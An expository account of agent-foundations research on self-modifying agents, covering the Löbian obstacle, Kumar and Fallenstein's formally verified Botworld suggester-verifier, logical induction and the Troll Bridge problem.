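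According to the same reply, modal UDT as stated needs a hypercomputer, an imaginary machine that can do what no ordinary computer can. The Haskell program avoids this only because it calculates the result of the proof search without carrying it out. Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher who visited MIRI for two days in 2014, worked with Soares and Fallenstein on a version of the optimality theorem for proofs of limited length. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Critch later proved a form of Löb's theorem for agents with limited resources. These results show that some conclusions still hold when the proof search is limited. They don't cover what an agent should do when time runs out before it has proved anything useful, which is the usual situation for anyone making a decision. In that situation, modal UDT falls back on a default that somebody else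 has chosen.

The method also did not provide a general account of logical counterfactuals, some of which seem to make sense even though they suppose something impossible. Soares and Fallenstein noted that people can sensibly discuss how internet security would fail if P = NP (that is, if every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve). That discussion would still seem sensible if someone proved that P ≠ NP, although in formal logic anything follows from a falsehood. Modal UDT uses only provable implication, so in Fallenstein's variation on the five-and-ten problem it evaluates action 1 by a world in which arithmetic is inconsistent.

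Soares and Fallenstein also saw no clear way to extend the approach to worlds involving chance, where an agent must compare expected values. The agent would need probabilities conditional on actions it provably does not take, which have probability zero. They were unsure whether there is a satisfactory general theory of what to suppose would happen if the agent took such an action. Giving the agent probabilities for mathematical claims did not remove the difficulty. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes the same kind of spurious reasoning in agents that use probabilities instead of proofs, where occasional random actions replace the chicken rule.

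## The attempt to build a provably safe self-modifying Botworld agent, 2015–2017

Unlike modal UDT, which runs the same program throughout, a robot in Botworld can replace its own program. Ramana Kumar, a doctoral student at Cambridge who worked on proof assistants, and MIRI's Benja Fallenstein tried to build a robot that could do this and remain provably safe. The Future of Life Institute's *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* lists Kumar as primary investigator on a $36,750 grant for the work.

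In *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, a set of slides named after the grant, Kumar and Fallenstein (2017) described their goal as a Botworld agent that can turn itself into a provably safe agent of the same overall design. "Safe" might mean, for example, that a certain robot never gets destroyed. The agent might also raise the minimum score it guarantees over time.

The robot was meant to test a theory that existed only on paper. MIRI's *New paper* reports that Fallenstein thought people who studied only the mathematics might misjudge where the engineering difficulties lay. Kumar and Fallenstein wanted to find out whether all the details worked and how hard they were to get right. They also hoped to interest developers of proof assistants in this kind of reasoning.

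### Why a successor is hard to trust

In January 2015, MIRI released a report on the underlying problem, Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection*. An agent that improves itself must decide whether to hand control to a more capable version. It can't work out everything that version will do, because if it could, it would already be as capable. It can only reason in general terms, much as you can be confident that a chess champion will beat you without being able to predict her moves. MIRI's researchers modeled this general reasoning as formal proof.

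The agent design they used is the suggester-verifier, which Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe as follows. The agent has a fallback policy, which can be as dull as "do nothing". It also has a suggester, a clever program that nobody fully trusts. After an observation o, the fallback policy gives an action f. The suggester may propose a different action a, but it must supply a proof, in some formal theory T, of

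EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f)

where EU(o, a) is the expected utility of action a after observation o. A simple, trusted program, the verifier, checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action a, and otherwise it takes f. The verifier never has to calculate any expected utilities, because it only checks proofs about how they are defined. The design closely resembles Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, an earlier proposal for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the rewrite is worthwhile.

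It is easy for a person to see why this agent does at least as well as its fallback. Either it takes the fallback action, or T has proved that its action is no worse, and we believe what T proves. The trouble starts when the agent tries to use the same argument about a successor:

1. The agent considers an action that will replace it with a new suggester-verifier, which checks proofs in a theory T′.
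2. By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove in T that the successor will either take its own fallback action or take an action that T′ proves to be no worse.
3. To conclude that the successor's action really is no worse, the agent also needs T to prove "if T′ proves p, then p" for the relevant statements p.
4. If T′ is the same theory as T, Löb's theorem allows this only for statements that T already proves.

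If T could prove that whatever it proves about the successor's actions is true, it would therefore prove that no possible action is worse than the successor's fallback. With an ordinary theory such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, step 3 fails, so the agent cannot justify replacing itself even with an exact copy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had named this the Löbian obstacle.

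Fallenstein and Soares also gave an informal example of what goes wrong when an agent trusts its later self too much. An agent wants somebody to press a button and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or wait and face the same choice in the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or find a good argument that the button will get pressed anyway. It concludes that the button will get pressed in either case, so it waits. The agent reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button.

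This is the procrastination paradox. An agent whose theory is ZFC avoids it only because the Löbian obstacle keeps the agent from proving that waiting is safe, so it falls back on pressing the button. A good solution to the obstacle therefore has to let the agent trust its successor without bringing the paradox back. Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't automatically help. To get around the obstacle, Paul Christiano and others had designed a system that assigns probabilities to its own statements, but it turned out to have the paradox in almost the same form.

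### Descending trust

Step 3 causes no contradiction if the successor's theory is weaker than the agent's. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each further theory add the assumption that the one below it proves only true things:

Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ + "if Tₙ proves p, then p", for every statement p

An agent that uses T₇ can then justify building a successor that uses T₆, which can justify one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent reaches T₀, and this argument can't justify another rewrite. Kumar and Fallenstein's slides start at T₁₀₀, which allows a hundred rewrites.

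In the button example, an agent that starts at T₇ could put off pressing the button seven times, but it would have to press it at T₀. The delay is harmless here, and the paradox is gone. However, the agent has to give up some of its reasoning power at each rewrite, even though the point of rewriting was to improve. Fallenstein and Soares didn't find this very satisfactory either, but thought it might lead to something better.

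They considered another result more promising. There is an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each proves that the next one's theorems are true, so an agent can go on rewriting itself forever. But this works only for theorems of the form "at every time t, X holds", where a computer can check X for each t. That includes "at every time t, the AI has not destroyed the world" but excludes "the button gets pressed eventually", which no amount of waiting could refute. Fallenstein and Soares showed that comparisons of expected utility can be put in the required form if utility arrives over time and later utility counts for less.

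### Model polymorphism

Kumar and Fallenstein based their robot on model polymorphism, which lets an agent and all its successors use the same theory. The theory contains a symbol κ (kappa) for a whole number whose value it leaves open. The agent may then reason by this rule:

if κ > 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1)

If T proves something about κ without assuming a particular value for it, the claim should hold for every value, including κ − 1. The rule does not let T prove its own consistency. If φ is "0 = 1", which doesn't mention κ, the rule shows only that T is consistent if κ > 0, and T cannot prove that κ is not 0.

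The agent appears to lose something here too, because each use of the rule lowers κ by one. Kumar and Fallenstein explained the remedy in a second talk in 2017, at a conference on artificial intelligence and theorem proving. At step t, the agent requires a proof that its action is safe up to step t + κ, rather than forever.

Suppose the agent is at step 10, so it needs a proof of safety up to step 10 + κ. Its successor, at step 11, will act only on a proof of safety up to step 11 + κ. The agent trusts such a proof with κ − 1 in place of κ, which gives safety up to step 11 + (κ − 1) = 10 + κ, as required. If κ is 0, the agent only has to show that it is safe up to the present step, which doesn't require trusting its successor. The successor can use the same argument about its own successor, and so on indefinitely. Since the proofs hold whatever κ is, anyone who accepts the theory for every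 value of κ can conclude that the agent is safe for any number of steps.

### A proof assistant that contains its own logic

To put this on a computer, Kumar and Fallenstein needed software that could reason about its own proofs. They used HOL4, a proof assistant based on higher-order logic (HOL). *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, by Kumar and three colleagues, had already defined HOL inside HOL4 and proved it sound, meaning that anything provable in HOL is true in every model of the logic. A model is an interpretation of the logic's symbols that makes its axioms true.

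In 2015, Fallenstein and Kumar, in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, took the next step. They called the copy "inner HOL" and the logic of the proof assistant itself "outer HOL". They then wrote software that takes a statement p and produces a theorem of outer HOL, "if inner HOL proves p, then p". The argument runs as follows:

1. Assume that there is a set of a certain enormous size. From it, outer HOL can build a model of inner HOL.
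2. If inner HOL proves p, then p is true in this model, because inner HOL is sound.
3. The software produces a certificate, a theorem stating that p means the same thing in the model as it does outside. It does this by taking p apart and working upwards from its smallest pieces.
4. So p is true.

By Gödel's theorem, HOL can't prove such a result about itself without an extra assumption, which is the one made in step 1. The set in that assumption has to be as large as a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinity too large to reach by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by joining together a smaller number of smaller sets. The usual axioms of set theory don't establish that such a cardinal exists, although set theorists often study what would follow if it did.

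As a simple test, they let Safe(t, v) mean that v does not equal t + 1. "Safe(t, 0) for every t" is then true, since t + 1 is never 0 for a whole number t. "Safe(t, 1) for every t" is false, because it fails when t is 0. The software can produce "if inner HOL proves it, then it is true" for both statements. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because outer HOL has the extra assumption and inner HOL does not.

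That difference also means the agent can use the result only once. A successor that reasons in inner HOL has no large cardinal to assume, so it can't trust a successor of its own. Adding the assumption to the statement p doesn't fix this, because the set in step 1 must be larger than any set that p talks about. If p mentioned that same set, the software would require the set to be smaller than itself. Using a second, smaller set for the inner logic works, but outer HOL then has to assume two inaccessible cardinals so that inner HOL can assume one, which is descending trust again with cardinals in place of theories.

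Fallenstein and Kumar turned the number of cardinals into the κ of model polymorphism. They wrote LCA(t) for the assumption that there are t inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the last. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with an updated version. Safe(t, v) now means that version v, and any versions it allows to replace it, behave safely for t updates. The system installs version v only with a proof that

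for every t, LCA(t) → Safe(t, v)

The software then yields

for every t, LCA(t + 1) → Safe(t, v)

so trusting the proof costs one cardinal. But installing v also uses up one of the updates. To show that the original system is safe for t + 1 updates, one needs to know only that every version it accepts is safe for t updates. So LCA(t + 1) is enough to show that the original system is safe for t + 1 updates, and the two losses cancel. The original system meets the same condition that it sets for its replacements, so an updated version can keep the same rule and pass.

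The remaining assumption is that LCA(t) holds for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar noted that this assumption can be satisfied if there is a Mahlo cardinal, a still larger kind of infinity. The name "model polymorphism" comes, roughly, from the way the proof may build a slightly different model for each t.

The implementation took around 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of proof script for constructing models alone. Some difficulties were not obvious from the earlier theory. The most important of these, according to MIRI, came from a feature of HOL that lets a single definition apply to many types of object, such as a list of numbers and a list of words. The software has to track every version of a definition that a statement uses and keep the versions separate.

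As Fallenstein and Kumar point out, a designer could avoid most of this by never letting the system change the part that approves updates. Each update would need a proof that it is safe until the next replacement, and a simple text comparison would confirm that the replacement mechanism hadn't changed. People would then have to establish only once that the mechanism is trustworthy. Milawa, an existing theorem prover, can even replace its whole proof checker if it has a proof that the new checker accepts only what the old one could have proved.

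Fallenstein and Soares argued in 2014 that a safe agent might need more freedom than that, because a self-improving agent might eventually choose a very different architecture, such as one spread over many computers. They thought a model should treat such a change like any other action. They also expected an agent to leave most of its architecture alone most of the time. A fixed verifier would cover these ordinary cases, and the Löbian obstacle matters when the verifier itself has to change.

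### The robot and its world

Kumar and Fallenstein rewrote Botworld's rules as definitions in HOL4. A function called step takes the state of the whole grid and returns the next state. Robots now run programs written in CakeML instead of the primitive constree language. CakeML is a general-purpose language with a compiler that Kumar and others had proved correct. A proof about a robot can therefore refer to an exact definition of what its program does.

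Before a robot can prove that one action is at least as good as another, it needs a way to describe what would happen after each. Kumar and Fallenstein used a "state with a hole", a description of the grid that is complete except for the robot's choice. The choice consists of a command a for the next step and a policy π, which is the program the robot will run afterwards. A function called steph fills the hole with a choice and computes the robot's next observation and the next state of the grid.

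The robot's program then works like this:

1. Run the default policy to get a default choice (π, a).
2. Give the suggester the robot's observation and the default choice. It returns an alternative (π′, a′) and a theorem.
3. Check that the theorem has the right form, which is u(h(π′, a′)) ≥ u(h(π, a)), where h is the state with a hole and u is the utility.
4. If it does, write the alternative to the robot's memory. Otherwise, write the default.

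For example, the default might be to stay put and keep the same program. The suggester might propose moving left and switching to a faster program, with a proof that this is no worse than the default. The agent thus decides whether to rewrite itself in the same way it decides whether to move.

The hole avoids the five-and-ten problem, at least for the choice the robot is about to make. Both sides of the comparison describe a definite state, even though the robot will bring about only one, so a proof can't use the fact that the robot won't take an action to derive absurd conclusions about that action. But everything outside the hole stays the same whatever goes into it. If another robot has already copied this robot's program and predicted its choice, the prediction is part of the fixed surroundings. The robot's reasoning about Newcomb's problem would then be much like causal decision theory,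 and it would take both boxes.

The self-modifying robot would be better placed than AIXItl in the Precommitment game, where Omega trades only with a robot whose registers are arranged in a certain way. AIXItl could choose only its output, but this robot also chooses its next program, which Omega would later inspect. A suggester that could work out Omega's rule and prove that following it would benefit the robot could in principle win.

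### What existed in January 2017

Kumar and Fallenstein reported their progress at a conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar, California. They had put their code in a public repository, Botworld.HOL, and posted a draft report online, but they had not finished the agent.

| Part | Purpose | State |
|---|---|---|
| CakeML | Language for the robots' programs, with a verified compiler | In place |
| Translator from HOL to CakeML | Turns definitions into programs and proves that they match | In place |
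| Candle | A theorem prover that is itself proved correct | In progress |
| Translator from HOL4 to Candle's logic | Lets HOL4 reason about what Candle can prove | In place |
| Model-polymorphism library | Lets the agent trust its successors' proofs | In progress |
| Formal Botworld | Exact rules of the world | In place |
| Suggester-verifier | The agent's program | Designed |
| Proof that the suggester-verifier is correct | The safety guarantee | Partial |

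Kumar and Fallenstein described two difficulties. One was in step 2 of the robot's program, where the robot runs the suggester. The robot receives the suggester as data, and CakeML had no way to run a program that arrived as data. They worked around this by pasting the suggester's code into the robot's program in advance. They would have preferred a built-in command, usually called eval, that runs any code it receives, but nobody had yet exactly defined such a command for CakeML or produced a verified implementation.

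The other difficulty was the number of definitions. The suggester's proof has to be about Botworld, so the logic inside the robot needs its own copy of Botworld's rules, along with the utility function and the definitions for model polymorphism. The 2015 software had to process all of these, and its running time grew faster than their number. Kumar and Fallenstein had started on a replacement that treats definitions as axioms wherever possible instead of building them up. They were also automating the translation between levels, since it is easy to lose track of which copy of the logic a statement belongs to.

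Kumar concluded that the agent "looks possible, but with more effort than anticipated". He estimated that it would take 4 person-years, on top of the more than 25 that had already gone into CakeML and the other prerequisites. The grant would not have paid anyone for that long. There is no sign that anybody finished the agent.

The estimate is probably the project's most useful result. The argument that a successor is safe takes a few lines on paper, and Botworld is far simpler than any real environment, but making the argument work there still needed years of specialist labour. The estimate also covers only the machinery, since Kumar and Fallenstein's list doesn't include a suggester that could come up with useful rewrites and prove theorems about them.

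Even a finished robot would have been safe only by a formal definition of safety, and only in a world whose laws it knew exactly. The slides put "Specifications needed!" at the top of their list for applying formal methods to AI, and suggested designs that could use logical induction and other reasoning that doesn't depend on proof. Fallenstein and Soares had conceded in 2014 that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but defended it as a natural tool for reasoning about source code, which an agent must do before it rewrites itself.

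### Later tools and a later attempt

CakeML has since gained the missing command. *Cakes That Bake Cakes* (Sewell, Myreen and colleagues, 2023), which Kumar co-wrote, added a verified operation called Eval. It lets a running program compile new code, place it in memory after the existing code, and jump to it. The old and new code can call each other and share data.

The hard part was proving the compiler correct. CakeML's compiler translates a program through a series of simpler languages, and the proof has to define what the program means in each one. Freshly compiled machine code is a string of bytes with no obvious meaning in the higher languages. Sewell and colleagues therefore added to the proof an imaginary list of every program that Eval will receive. At each call, the proof takes the next program from the list, checks that the bytes are what the compiler would produce from it, and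 gives the bytes that program's meaning. The list exists only in the proof, so it doesn't slow down the running code.

The main goal was to finish Candle, another gap in 2017. Candle now works. It loaded its standard library in 98 seconds, using Eval 4,356 times. An established but unverified prover took about 75 seconds to load its own version. Eval still never frees the memory that old code occupied, so a program that rewrote itself indefinitely would eventually run out of memory and stop. Eval also runs only on Linux machines with one type of processor.

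Eval therefore removes the first obstacle that Kumar and Fallenstein named, but not the burden of carrying so many definitions into the inner logic. A 2026 project, emberian's public repository *svenvs*, seems to have run into a similar problem. It is meant to let an untrusted program act, and change itself, only with proofs that a verified checker accepts. It doesn't mention Botworld, but it builds on CakeML and Candle, and it relies on the software from the 2015 paper for the step that involves Löb's theorem.

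The project has not completed that step. According to its documentation, it has machine-checked proofs for many kinds of self-modification, including changes that make the proof checker faster without making its logic stronger. For a checker that approves a logically stronger successor, the project assumes the reflection principle without proving it. The 2015 library should be able to supply the principle, but the computation needs more processing power and memory than emberian had. This is one person's project and nobody appears to have reviewed it, so its claims of success need caution. The proofs also, according to the documentation, cover only the checks around the program and don't show that the program inside is safe.

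The general idea has also returned in academic computer science. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues that self-modifying programs should have to supply proofs with their modifications, and that progress in verification and large language models makes this worth revisiting. The suggester-verifier always allowed for an untrusted suggester, but there was no obvious candidate in 2017.

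## Logical induction: from proofs to probabilities, 2016–2018

FairBot, modal UDT and the suggester-verifier treat a mathematical claim as either proved or not proved, and if they find no proof, they take a preset action. But people regularly act on mathematical claims they haven't had time to settle. A number theorist can be fairly sure that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, though nobody has proved it, and become surer when a colleague proves something related.

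Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with the 87,653rd digit of π. Suppose that this digit is a 7. Then 1 + 1 = 2 implies that it is a 7, because in logic any statement implies every true statement. By the laws of probability, a claim is at least as probable as any statement that implies it. A perfect reasoner must therefore be as certain of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if she has never computed it. I. J. Good had recognised this problem by 1950.

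The paper's five authors were Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor, all of MIRI. The institute's research agenda had already listed logical uncertainty as a separate problem from decision theory. The five offered a partial solution and stressed that their algorithm does not make decisions. They mentioned one link with the earlier work. Mathematicians can sensibly discuss what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, and an agent with a fixed program has to ask a similar question about the actions it won't take. The five thought it reasonable to hope that a good reasoner about unsettled mathematics would handle such questions well.

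### A market in mathematical claims

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in an imaginary market that opens every day, forever, and trades shares in mathematical sentences. A share in the sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner sets the prices and must buy and sell at them. Its price for φ on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is the probability it assigns to φ that day.

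The market also receives a growing list of theorems. On day n, for example, the list might contain everything Peano Arithmetic (PA) can prove in at most n characters. A good market assigns sensible prices to sentences long before they appear on the list.

A trader is a program that produces a rule each day for how many shares to buy or sell, depending on the prices so far. The program must run in polynomial time, which means its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The rule must also be continuous, so a tiny change in price can't cause a sudden jump in the order.

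Continuity matters because some sentences are about the market itself, such as "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If a trader could buy this sentence at every price below 50 cents and sell it at every other price, no price would stop it from trading. A continuous rule that buys at one price and sells at another must make no trade at some price in between.

On day n, a trader's cash and shares have a total value under each labelling of sentences as true or false that agrees with the list so far and with the usual rules for "and", "or" and "not". The trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and all such labellings, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a **logical inductor** if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

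Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem reaches the list on day 11, the trader has spent $5 by then, which is the most it could have lost. From then on it is certain to gain 50 cents a day, so it exploits the market.

A trader can also exploit a market through sentences that PA can neither prove nor refute. Suppose φ and ψ are two such sentences, but PA proves "φ or ψ". A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, every remaining labelling makes at least one of them true, so the shares are worth at least $10. If the market never corrects these prices, the trader can repeat the purchase forever.

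The criterion weakens an older standard, that a reasoner should never accept a set of bets that is sure to lose. A traditional argument for the laws of probability relies on this standard, because anyone who breaks the laws will accept such bets. But a bookmaker can construct them from any mathematical fact that the other person doesn't know, so only someone who knew all of mathematics could meet the standard. A logical inductor can lose money to a well-informed trader, but not an unlimited amount if the trader runs in polynomial time and risks only a limited sum.

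### Mispriced digits of π

One example is a series of claims that particular digits of π are 7s, where each digit is far enough past the previous one to take much longer to compute. Suppose that one in ten of these digits is a 7, that no fast method can predict which, and that the market prices each new claim at 30 cents.

A trader can sell one share, wait until the theorem list settles the claim, and then sell a share in a later one. It gains 30 cents when the digit is not a 7 and loses 70 cents when it is. In 100 typical sales it takes in $30 and pays out $10, for a profit of $20. If the first five digits are all 7s, it is down $3.50. But the proportion of 7s approaches one in ten, so its losses stay bounded while its profits grow without limit. The trader therefore exploits the market, which means the market is not a logical inductor.

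The trader has to wait because selling a share every day would leave it with a growing number of unsettled claims. Some labelling would make all of them true, at a loss of 70 cents each, so the trader's possible losses would have no limit. It would then not count as exploiting the market, even though its average profit would be the same.

The market also loses money at a price of 4 cents, because a trader that buys under the same conditions pays $4 for 100 shares and receives about $10. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for any pseudorandom series of claims, meaning one in which no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out a subseries where the claims are true more or less often than in the whole.

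### How the algorithm finds its prices

The criterion would be of little use if no computable market could meet it. Garrabrant and his co-authors therefore constructed one, in four steps.

1. **List the traders.** The algorithm goes through all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit. If a program doesn't produce a valid trading rule within its limit, it makes no trade that day. Every polynomial-time trader appears somewhere on this list, and on day n the algorithm considers the first n.
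2. **Limit their budgets.** The algorithm makes a copy of each trader with a budget of $1, another with $2, and so on. It scales down any order that could lose more than a copy has left, and stops a copy from trading once it could have lost everything.
3. **Combine them.** The algorithm adds all the orders into those of one large trader, giving trader number k with a budget of b dollars a weight of 2^(−k−b). Trader 1 with $1 gets a weight of 1/4, and trader 3 with $2 gets 1/32. All the copies together can lose at most $2, so the bad traders can't cancel out the unlimited profits of a good one. If any trader on the list exploits the market, the combined trader does too.
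4. **Set the prices.** The algorithm looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

The last step depends on a fixed point, a set of prices that a certain adjustment leaves unchanged. The adjustment adds the number of shares ordered to the price and cuts off the result at $0 and $1. Suppose the only trader orders 0.10 − p shares of a claim about π when the claim's price is p dollars. At 30 cents it sells 0.20 of a share, so the adjusted price is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. At 4 cents it buys 0.06 of a share, and the adjusted price is again 0.10. At 10 cents, the fixed point, it orders nothing, so the price doesn't change.

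With many traders and many sentences, the right prices are harder to find, but Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that they exist. By this theorem, if the points of a solid cube are moved continuously within the cube, at least one point ends up where it started. At the prices this point represents, the combined trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost $0, so it can't make a profit.

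A computer can't always write down the exact fixed point, so the algorithm tries one finite list of fractions after another until it finds prices at which day n's trade can't gain more than 2^(−n) dollars. On day 10 this limit is about a tenth of a cent, so for the single trader above, any price between about 9.9 and 10.9 cents would work. These daily limits add up to no more than $1, so the combined trader never gains more than $1, which means that no trader on the list exploits the market.

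### What follows from the criterion

"Logical Induction" lists 17 properties that people had wanted in a system that reasons about unsettled mathematics. The researchers designed their algorithm to satisfy two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten others follow. Most of the proofs describe a trader that would exploit the algorithm if the property failed.

The simplest result is that every price converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, making at least 20 cents each time. The limiting prices also obey the laws of probability, and they are 1 for theorems, 0 for sentences that the axioms refute, and something in between for sentences that the axioms leave open.

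Logical inductors can assign high probabilities to theorems before finding proofs, because they learn patterns. A much simpler procedure could also reach the right answer for theorems eventually, by giving every sentence a probability of 0 until it finds a proof. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although there is no general proof that it does, and running it on input n takes until day 2ⁿ. As n grows, the probability that a logical inductor gives on day n to the output for input n being 0, 1 or 2 still approaches 1. The same holds for any series of theorems that an efficient program can write down, however long the proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

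Logical inductors also learn how claims are related. For example, the probabilities they assign to the outputs 0, 1 and 2 approach a total of 1, even when they cannot predict which output is correct.

Calibration means that about 80% of the claims a reasoner gives a probability of 80% are true. A logical inductor achieves this whenever the proportion of true claims settles down, but in some series the proportion never does. In one of the paper's examples, claims come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more, and a single unpredictable digit of π makes each whole group true or false. A probability of 50% is right for each claim when it comes up, but if a group of a billion claims turns out to be true, at least 90% of the claims so far are true. The theorem guarantees only that the proportion will return close to 50% again and again.

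Since PA can describe the market's own algorithm, the market can also price sentences about its own prices. For a series of claims about what its prices are today, its probabilities approach the correct answers. A harder case is a sentence about its own price, such as "the price of this sentence on day n will be below 80 cents". As n grows, the sentence's price on day n gets so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on.

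Logical inductors also have a form of self-trust. The market's current probability for a sentence φ approaches the expected value of the probability it will give φ later. Once the market has learned the pattern, its probability for φ, conditional on later giving φ more than 95%, is at least about 95%, even if its current probability for φ is low. "Logical Induction" states this condition with a continuous threshold, because a sharp one would make the theorem false for sentences that refer to their own future price.

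Almost all these guarantees are about what happens eventually, so a market could set every price to zero on day 23 and still be a logical inductor. The paper gives bounds on how long the guarantees take to hold, but describes them as poor.

### What changed for the earlier problems

A logical inductor avoids part of the difficulty that Löb's theorem had caused. PA can't prove its own consistency, but a logical inductor that learns from PA assigns a probability approaching 1, as n grows, to the claim that a search of f(n) steps will find no contradiction in PA. This holds for any computable function f, however fast it grows. The probability it assigns to PA's consistency with no limit on the search stays below 1, since PA leaves that question open.

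This form of trust is much more relaxed than the suggester-verifier's, but it is trust in later probabilities, and a self-modifying agent has to decide whether to trust a successor's actions. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but add that he did not go on to prove that such agents would preserve their own properties when they change. *Understanding Trust* sketches basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility under several versions of updateless decision theory.

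Logical induction also supplied part of what Wei Dai had left to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" in 2009. A logical inductor has two things that modal UDT lacked: probabilities for claims about what a program will output, and a well-behaved notion of expected value for unsettled quantities.

Logical induction did not supply logical counterfactuals. The obvious way to compare actions is to compute the probability of each outcome given each action. The paper defines the probability of φ given ψ in the usual way, as the probability of both divided by the probability of ψ, but sets it to 1 if ψ has probability 0. This rule produces the numerical counterpart of a spurious proof. If an agent is certain it won't take a $10 note, then "I get $10" and "I get nothing" both have probability 1 given that it does.

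Even when ψ has a nonzero probability, the conditional probability may be poor on a given day. In one example in the paper, a market gives 12% to "φ and ψ" but only 1% to ψ, because its prices don't yet follow the rules for "and" in that case. Dividing them would give a conditional probability of 1,200%, so the definition caps it at 100%.

The algorithm also has no way to focus on the claims that affect a decision, as an agent with only an hour to decide would want to do. "Logical Induction" lists this ability among the desired properties that the algorithm does not achieve.

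### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's post *Troll Bridge* describes a problem in which agents that reason with probabilities still go wrong because of Löb's theorem. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat, and probably the troll story to Benson-Tilsen.

An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason. A safe crossing is worth 10, an explosion −10, and staying off the bridge 0. In the first version of the problem, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The agent takes the action for which PA proves the highest payoff, and crosses if there is a tie.

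1. Suppose PA proves "if I cross, I get −10".
2. Suppose the agent nevertheless crosses. It must have found a proof that crossing pays 10, or at least 0.
3. A payoff can't be two different numbers, so the two proofs together show that the agent does not cross. But it does cross, and PA can prove this too, by checking the proof that led the agent to do so. PA is therefore inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
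5. So if "if I cross, I get −10" is provable, it is true. The argument used only the source code of the agent and the troll, so PA can carry it out.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if I cross, I get −10". The agent stays off the bridge.

Staying off the bridge may be defensible, because the agent can't prove that its logic is consistent. Demski objects that the agent is certain the bridge would explode if it crossed, when it should be unsure. It reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

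Stuart Armstrong objected that the argument depends heavily on the details of the agent's code. The numbered-worlds method from the earlier sections confirms this for ties.

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If the agent crosses in a tie** | crosses, gets −10 | stays off, gets 0 | stays off, gets 0 |
| **If it stays off in a tie** | stays off, gets 0 | crosses, gets 10 | crosses, gets 10 |

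PA counts as inconsistent only at world 0, where every payoff is provable and the agent's choice depends only on how it breaks ties. The agent that crosses there gets −10, which rules out any later proof that crossing is safe. The other agent does not cross there, so it goes on to cross safely. Demski replied that it is worrying if an agent's good sense depends on such a detail, and that one can usually change the troll to match the changed agent.

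The version with probabilities is harder to excuse. The agent now assigns probabilities, giving anything provable a probability of 1. It follows a form of the chicken rule, crossing if it gives crossing a probability of 0 and staying off if it gives staying off a probability of 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, staying off if the expected payoffs are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

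Suppose again that "if I cross, I get −10" is provable and that the agent crosses. Since it would expect a payoff of −10, only the chicken rule could have made it cross, so the bridge explodes. As before, the claim is true if it is provable, so by Löb's theorem it is provable. The agent becomes certain that the bridge will explode if it crosses.

The agent stays certain however small the danger is. Suppose an explosion has a payoff of −0.000001 and the agent should give it a probability of 1%. Crossing would then be worth about 9.9 on average, but the agent still refuses because it never takes probabilities into account. A commenter gave a more sensible-sounding version of the agent's reasoning: if I crossed, I would have to be inconsistent, so I had better not. Demski replied that a chess player judging a move has to work out its consequences without first assuming that only a lunatic would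 play it. Otherwise the player might avoid a good move only because they already avoid it.

Demski compares the problem to the smoking lesion problem, an old objection to evidential decision theory. In that problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. Evidential decision theory seems to recommend not smoking, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. The agent at the bridge likewise treats its own action as evidence of an internal fault. Both agents evaluate an action by adding it to what they know, as if they had observed it.

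Demski lets the troll punish random crossings too, because they are also crossings for a bad reason, even though occasional random crossings might be expected to help an agent learn. He applies this to logical inductors using an agent that sometimes acts at random and otherwise follows what he calls LIDT, a decision theory built on logical induction. According to Demski, this agent may cross successfully for a long time, get 10 each time and appear to learn that the bridge is safe. Then it notices the Löbian proof and stops crossing.

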